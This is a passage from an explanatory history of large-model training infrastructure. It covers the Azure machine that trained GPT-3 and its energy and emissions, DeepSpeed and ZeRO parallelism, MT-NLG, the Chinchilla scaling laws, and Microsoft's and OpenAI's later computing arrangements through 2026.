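Microsoft's Scott and Russinovich have both said that this machine trained GPT-3. Scott called it "the supercomputing environment that trained GPT-3" at Build in 2024. It is less certain how much of the machine OpenAI used. Brown and colleagues write only that they used "part of a high-bandwidth cluster provided by Microsoft". NVIDIA's engineers give a figure of "roughly 10,000 GPUs", which would be the whole machine, but they cite no source for it (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, *Efficient Large-Scale Language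 Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, 2021).

The most detailed estimate comes from researchers at Google and Berkeley. For *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021), they obtained measurements from OpenAI, which told them that each V100 had averaged 24.6 teraFLOP/s on GPT-3. That is a fifth of the card's 16-bit peak. At that speed, the run needed

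3.14 × 10^23 / (24.6 × 10^12 × 86,400 seconds per day) ≈ 147,700 GPU-days.

On 10,000 GPUs this would take 14.8 days, but OpenAI did not supply that GPU count, so the actual run may have taken a different time. Patterson and colleagues took the count from an NVIDIA press release because they needed a number for their table, and they point out that 1,000 GPUs for 20 weeks would have used the same energy. Narayanan and colleagues give a lower total of 288 years on a single V100, or about 105,000 GPU-days. They must have assumed a higher speed per GPU than OpenAI measured.

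The dates also conflict. Russinovich said Microsoft built the machine "back in 2019", but Microsoft's 2023 brochure *Azure AI Infrastructure* describes it as "completed in May 2020". Patterson and colleagues date the training run to 2020.

If Microsoft really finished the machine in May, OpenAI can hardly have used all of it to train GPT-3. Training on the full machine would have taken over two weeks, and the team then had to test the model on more than two dozen data sets and write the paper by 28 May. Interruptions would have lengthened the training, because OpenAI's largest jobs stopped entirely if any one server failed and had to restart from the last saved copy.

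The accounts are consistent if Microsoft built the machine in stages. Microsoft said in 2023 that it had added capacity to its GPU clusters incrementally. If it did so here, construction could have begun in 2019, and OpenAI could have trained GPT-3 on the part that was ready, for example on 5,000 GPUs for a month. This is a reconstruction, and the brochure's date may be the announcement date. But construction in stages would fit the words "part of" in the GPT-3 paper, which is a firsthand account of the training.

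By the time Microsoft described Turing-NLG at Build as the world's largest publicly available language model, OpenAI had almost certainly finished training one ten times larger on Microsoft's own machines.

### Electricity and emissions

The uncertainty over the number of GPUs does not affect the estimate of electricity, which depends only on total GPU-days. OpenAI measured an average of 330 watts per GPU, including its share of the server, and reported that the data centre used 10 per cent more power than the computers themselves, mainly for cooling and power distribution. Patterson and colleagues could therefore calculate

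147,700 GPU-days × 24 hours × 0.33 kilowatts × 1.10 ≈ 1,287,000 kilowatt-hours,

or 1,287 megawatt-hours (MWh). By their estimate, Google's T5 took 86 MWh.

An earlier estimate, in *Carbontracker* (2020), was about 189 MWh, less than a sixth of the later figure. It assumed that the GPUs were V100S cards running at their full rated speed of 130 teraFLOP/s and drawing their rated power. GPUs do not run at their rated speed throughout a large training job, so the later estimate, which is based on OpenAI's measurements, is much better.

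The emissions figure is less reliable because Microsoft had not disclosed where the machine was. Patterson and colleagues multiplied the electricity by the US average of 0.429 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour and got 552 tonnes, about what a passenger jet emits on three round trips between San Francisco and New York. A different grid could change the result greatly. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026), a review that still uses the 1,287 MWh figure, compares GPT-3 with BLOOM, a later model of about the same size. Training BLOOM took 433 MWh, a third as much electricity, but caused only about a twentieth of the emissions because its grid emitted 0.057 kg per kilowatt-hour.

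Both GPT-3 figures cover a single training run. Training the seven smaller models would add about a seventh to the computation, and failed or experimental runs would add an unknown amount.

### GPT-3 and Turing-NLG compared

On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, Turing-NLG had gained only about 1.5 percentage points from a doubling of parameters. Some researchers saw this as a sign of diminishing returns and argued that adding ever more hardware and data was "not the path forward". Brown and colleagues quoted that argument and responded with GPT-3's results.

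| Model | Examples in the prompt | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-NLG, 17 billion parameters | none | 68.0% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | none | 76.2% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | one | 72.5% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | several | 86.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two results without examples. GPT-3 gained 8.2 points from a tenfold increase in parameters, or about 2.4 points per doubling, so returns had not diminished since Turing-NLG. Besides being larger, though, GPT-3 learned from more text and from a different mixture of it.

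The jump to 86.4 per cent came from a change in how OpenAI posed the question. LAMBADA tests prediction of a sentence's final word, but nothing in the usual prompt indicates that the word must end the sentence, so a language model gives some probability to words that would continue it. Brown and colleagues rewrote the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises and put several solved ones before the one to be answered. From these the model could infer, without further training, that the answer was a single closing word. Providing only one solved exercise lowered the score.

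The paper was mainly about this way of using a model, which OpenAI called few-shot learning. Microsoft's Project Turing, by contrast, had trained Turing-NLG further on thousands of examples for each new task. Few-shot learning suited a platform better, because a developer could adapt the model just by writing a prompt.

Given several examples, even the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model scored higher than Turing-NLG, which was six times its size and had taken over three times as much computation to train. Turing-NLG's score came from the ordinary version of the test, and examples might have helped it too, so the smaller model was not necessarily better.

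OpenAI had tried to remove test passages from GPT-3's training text, but a bug in the filter let some through, and retraining the model would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues found that a "significant minority" of LAMBADA appeared to be in the training data, but their analysis suggested that this had a negligible effect on the scores.

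## September 2020 to 2026: MT-NLG, the spread of ZeRO and larger machines

OpenAI had apparently trained GPT-3 without Microsoft's software, so DeepSpeed was still untested on a model of that size. Microsoft extended the library twice over the following year. In 2021, Microsoft and NVIDIA together trained Megatron-Turing NLG (MT-NLG), a Turing model three times as large as GPT-3. Within months, Google's laboratory DeepMind had outperformed it with a model less than a seventh of its size.

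### Three kinds of parallelism at once

In September 2020 Microsoft added pipeline parallelism to DeepSpeed, so users could combine it with Megatron-LM's tensor parallelism and data parallelism under ZeRO. This "3D parallelism" uses each method over the connections that suit it. Tensor parallelism stays inside a server, pipeline parallelism runs between servers, and data parallelism adds copies of the whole arrangement. Each GPU averages gradients only for its own piece of the model, and the gradients for different pieces travel over separate links at the same time.

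To demonstrate the method, Microsoft ran a trillion-parameter model on 800 V100 GPUs. It divided the model's 298 layers into 50 groups and split each layer across the 16 GPUs assigned to its group. The model states took up 16 TB, or 20 GB per GPU. Each GPU ran at 47 teraFLOP/s, for a total of nearly 38 petaFLOP/s.

A single copy of the model spanned all 800 GPUs, so ZeRO had no duplicates to remove. Tensor and pipeline parallelism made a model of that size possible. The demonstration was only a speed test. Microsoft estimated that fully training such a model would take 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which would have occupied those 800 GPUs for more than four years.

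### Using the rest of the server's memory

The same release included ZeRO-Offload, which moves part of the model states from the GPU to the server's main memory. With it, a single V100 could train a model with 13 billion parameters, about ten times the usual limit. The 16-bit parameters take up 26 GB and fit on the card. The gradients and the optimizer's data take up another 182 GB in main memory, where the CPU updates the parameters.

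ZeRO-Infinity, which followed in April 2021, put ZeRO's third stage into practice and could also keep the model states on solid-state disks. According to Microsoft Research's *ZeRO-Infinity and DeepSpeed* (2021), a DGX-2 server had three times as much CPU memory as GPU memory, and over 50 times as much disk space. The disks were slow, at about 25 GB per second for the whole server, compared with roughly 1,000 GB per second for one GPU's memory, so the software is designed to move data while the GPUs are computing.

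Microsoft ran a model of over 30 trillion parameters this way on 512 V100s, at 25 petaFLOP/s in total. Users didn't have to rewrite their models, which tensor or pipeline parallelism usually required. By then, the popular toolkits Hugging Face Transformers and PyTorch Lightning let them turn on DeepSpeed with a single setting.

### NVIDIA's objections

NVIDIA's engineers replied that fitting a model into memory is of little use if training it takes too long. Narayanan and colleagues wrote that training a very large model on a few GPUs could take thousands of years. The arithmetic supports them. They assumed that a trillion-parameter model would need 450 billion tokens. With the same amount of text, and eight operations per parameter per token, Microsoft's 30-trillion-parameter model would take

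8 × (30 × 10^12) × (450 × 10^9) / (25 × 10^15 per second) ≈ 4.3 × 10^9 seconds,

or about 137 years.

The objection applies less to fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples. Microsoft also promoted ZeRO-Infinity for fine-tuning. One GPU would take about three days to fine-tune a model of GPT-3's size on ten million tokens, if it matched the average speed per GPU in the 512-GPU test.

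Narayanan and colleagues also tested ZeRO's third stage against their own combination of tensor, pipeline and data parallelism. They used A100s, the successors to the V100, and estimated how long training on 300 billion tokens would take with each method.

| Parameters | GPUs | ZeRO stage 3, teraFLOP/s per GPU | Training time | NVIDIA's combination, teraFLOP/s per GPU | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
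| 175 billion | 384 | 144 | 90 days | 153 | 84 days |
| 175 billion | 768 | 88 | 74 days | 149 | 43 days |
| 175 billion | 1,536 | 44 | 74 days | 141 | 23 days |
| 530 billion | 1,120 | 98 | 137 days | 167 | 80 days |
| 530 billion | 2,240 | 48 | 140 days | 159 | 42 days |

The two methods were nearly equal on 384 GPUs, but under ZeRO, going from 768 GPUs to 1,536 saved no time. The engineers had kept the batch at 1,536 sequences, so each GPU's share fell from four sequences on 384 GPUs to two on 768 and one on 1,536. Each GPU's traffic stayed at about a terabyte per step, and one sequence required too little computation to cover the time spent transferring that data.

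The 70 per cent advantage that the paper highlights comes from the middle of this range. At the largest scale, NVIDIA's method was more than three times as fast.

NVIDIA tested stage 3 without any tensor parallelism and acknowledged that adding some might have helped. A year earlier, Microsoft had similarly chosen a comparison that favored ZeRO. NVIDIA's test still showed a real limit of stage 3, which works well when each GPU has several sequences to process but poorly when a developer spreads a fixed batch over thousands of GPUs to finish sooner.

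### Training MT-NLG

To train MT-NLG, the two companies combined tensor parallelism from Megatron-LM with pipeline and data parallelism from DeepSpeed (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022, *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*). The model has 530 billion parameters in 105 layers. Each copy occupied 280 A100 GPUs in 35 servers. Each server held three layers, with every layer split across the server's eight GPUs.

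Smith and colleagues count 20 bytes of model states per parameter instead of 16, because they also kept a 32-bit version of each gradient. The total is 10.6 terabytes, or 38 GB for each of the 280 GPUs. These A100s had 80 GB each, so the model states fitted even without ZeRO.

A pipeline of 35 stages takes a while to fill and empty. If each copy of the model processes MB micro-batches per step through PP stages, the share of time that the GPUs spend working is

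efficiency = MB / (MB + PP − 1).

The batch size was 1,920 sequences. On 280 servers, which hold eight copies of the model, each copy gets 240 sequences. If a copy processes them one at a time, the efficiency is 240 / (240 + 34) = 88 per cent. On 420 servers, there are twelve copies with 160 sequences each, and the efficiency drops to 82 per cent.

The measured speed fell too, from 126 teraFLOP/s per GPU on 280 servers to 121 on 350 and 113 on 420. By this formula, idle time in the pipeline accounts for more than half of the fall. The rest presumably comes from communication.

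The best of these speeds was only 40 per cent of the A100's peak. DeepSpeed evidently did not make MT-NLG's training faster, since Megatron-LM alone had reached 159 teraFLOP/s in NVIDIA's earlier test with a model of the same size on the same number of GPUs, though with a slightly larger batch.

The companies trained the model on NVIDIA's Selene supercomputer, not on Azure. Selene had 4,480 A100s, less than half as many GPUs as the OpenAI supercomputer, but its 16-bit peak was slightly higher, at 1.4 exaFLOP/s. At the measured speeds, the run would have taken five to seven weeks, depending on the number of servers used. MT-NLG's training used 270 billion tokens, slightly fewer than GPT-3's.

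MT-NLG's lead over GPT-3 varied widely between tests. On LAMBADA without examples, it scored 76.56 per cent to GPT-3's 76.20, a gain of about a third of a point with three times as many parameters. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, it scored 78.2 per cent to GPT-3's 60.5. When the prompt included several solved examples, the BoolQ gap narrowed to 84.8 against 77.5, so part of GPT-3's deficit probably came from difficulty with the question format.

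### Chinchilla and the end of the size race

DeepMind's researchers suspected that developers were spending their computing power on the wrong thing. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more text. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula for the error L of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

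L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text. MT-NLG had three times as many parameters as GPT-3 but trained on no more text, so it could reduce only the second term.

Training takes about 6ND operations, so a developer with a fixed budget must trade N against D. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow together. With ten times the computation, a developer should train a model about three times larger on about three times as much text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much text for the same increase. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the learning rate, which sets how far the optimizer moves the parameters at each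 step. The rate should decline during a run, but Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every length of training, which made short runs look worse than they would have with schedules matched to their length.

To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about two-thirds as much computation as MT-NLG. The table shows scores on prompts that contained no examples. Besides LAMBADA and BoolQ, it includes tests of choosing the most likely continuation (HellaSwag), working out what a pronoun refers to (Winogrande) and everyday physical knowledge (PIQA).

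| Test | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | MT-NLG, 530 billion | Chinchilla, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 76.2% | 76.6% | 77.4% |
| BoolQ | 60.5% | 78.2% | 83.7% |
| HellaSwag | 78.9% | 80.2% | 80.8% |
| Winogrande | 70.2% | 73.0% | 74.9% |
| PIQA | 81.0% | 82.0% | 81.8% |

Most of Chinchilla's leads over MT-NLG are small, and the two models were trained on different collections of text. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, allows a cleaner comparison because Chinchilla was trained with the same amount of computation and mostly the same sources of text. Chinchilla averaged 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0 per cent. Even a tie with Chinchilla would have counted against MT-NLG, which needs over seven times as much memory for its parameters and correspondingly more computation for every word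 it produces.

Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter and MT-NLG on about half a token. MT-NLG's predecessor, Turing-NLG, had been much closer to the right balance, with about nine. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model of roughly MT-NLG's size should have seen 11 trillion tokens, 40 times as many as it did. They concluded that the race for size was producing models that were "substantially underperforming" for the compute used to train them.

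Size still mattered after this, but developers stopped treating it as the main measure of progress. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the change as a shift of attention from the number of parameters to how computing power is divided. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest error only for a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use of a model may do better to train a smaller one for longer, since it will be cheaper to run.

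### ZeRO and DeepSpeed by 2026

ZeRO was also useful outside the race to build the largest models. Chinchilla's training software, which ran on Google's chips, split the optimizer's data across devices, and Hoffmann and colleagues cite the ZeRO paper for the method. PyTorch later gained its own equivalent of stage 3, called Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP), so developers can now split all the model states without installing DeepSpeed. PyTorch's engineers are still working on the weakness NVIDIA exposed. Version 2.13, from 2026, overlaps more of FSDP's communication with computation on large clusters, according to the PyTorch Foundation's *Driving the Future of Open Source AI*.

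Other organisations also used DeepSpeed itself for large models. DeepSpeed's website lists BLOOM (176 billion parameters), Jurassic-1 (178 billion) and GLM (130 billion), among others. The list is good evidence that the library worked outside Microsoft, but its models date from 2022 or earlier, so it doesn't show what the leading laboratories use now.

Microsoft gave up control of DeepSpeed in January 2025, when it contributed the library to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. DeepSpeed first joined LF AI & Data, the foundation's branch for AI software. On 7 May 2025 the PyTorch Foundation (2025) announced that it had accepted the project. It now governs DeepSpeed under rules meant to keep any one company from controlling it. DeepSpeed's website still calls the library "an integral part of Microsoft's AI at Scale initiative".

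Development has continued under the new owner. The team released six versions in the first quarter of 2026 and version 0.20.0 on 12 November. Recent work has sped up stage 3 communication on AMD's GPUs and added a way to split very long texts across GPUs. Hugging Face's libraries now include this splitting method. SuperOffload, a descendant of ZeRO-Offload for chips that closely couple a CPU and a GPU, earned an honourable mention for best paper at ASPLOS 2026, a computer systems conference.

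DeepSpeed had about 1.3 million downloads in 30 days, according to pepy.tech's *deepspeed*, a page of download statistics from late 2026. That figure includes automated downloads by testing systems, so far fewer people use the library.

### From Turing to MAI

Microsoft promised in 2020 to open-source the Turing models, but it appears never to have released Turing-NLG or MT-NLG for download. It had less reason to develop its own models further once it could use OpenAI's. Bing used a Turing model to answer questions in 2020, and in February 2023 it gained a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.

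Microsoft has since returned to building its own large models, under the name MAI, and presented MAI-Thinking-1 in June 2026. In *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, Sweezy (2026) links the new models to changes in the partnership agreement that left Microsoft free to compete with OpenAI.

The PyTorch Foundation names MAI-Thinking-1 among the models built with Ray, a tool for distributing work across many machines. The foundation also hosts DeepSpeed but does not say that Microsoft used it for the model. Microsoft may have used both, since they do different jobs, but there is no public sign that its newest models depend on DeepSpeed, the library it created for the Turing family.

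### Larger machines

Azure's supercomputers grew much faster than the Turing models had. Kevin Scott said in 2024 that Microsoft had delivered a second, larger machine to OpenAI in 2022, and that GPT-4 was trained on it. Instead of giving a GPU count, he compared the first machine to a shark and the second to an orca.

Microsoft disclosed more about Eagle, an Azure system with 14,400 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Eagle ranked third on the November 2023 TOP500 list with 561 petaFLOP/s, about ten times what the 2020 machine's GPUs would probably have scored. The gap is similar for AI work. Eagle had fewer than one and a half times as many GPUs, but each H100 can perform about eight times as many 16-bit operations per second as one of the V100s in the 2020 machine.

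Eagle was part of a larger installation. In May 2024 Mark Russinovich said that Microsoft had been adding the equivalent of five Eagles every month since November. This capacity was spread across Azure rather than built as a single machine.

A year later Scott Guthrie, the head of Microsoft's cloud business, showed a data centre under construction that would run "hundreds of thousands" of NVIDIA's GB200 GPUs as one cluster. It would have at least 20 times as many GPUs as the machine Microsoft announced in 2020.

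### OpenAI's use of Azure today

OpenAI no longer depends on Azure alone, as it did under the 2019 agreement. OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft announced the current terms on 27 April 2026:

- Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud provider. New OpenAI products appear first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot support what they need and chooses not to.
- OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud provider.
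- Microsoft may use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but no longer has exclusive rights to them.
- OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total. Microsoft no longer pays a share to OpenAI.

The change was less abrupt than it sounds. Foley (2026) points out in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's cloud services.

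OpenAI also remains a major customer of Microsoft. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports from Microsoft's quarterly filing that OpenAI accounted for $10 billion in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11 per cent of Microsoft's total revenue. Revenue on this scale makes it easy to see why Amy Hood valued OpenAI in 2019 more as a buyer of computing than as an investment.
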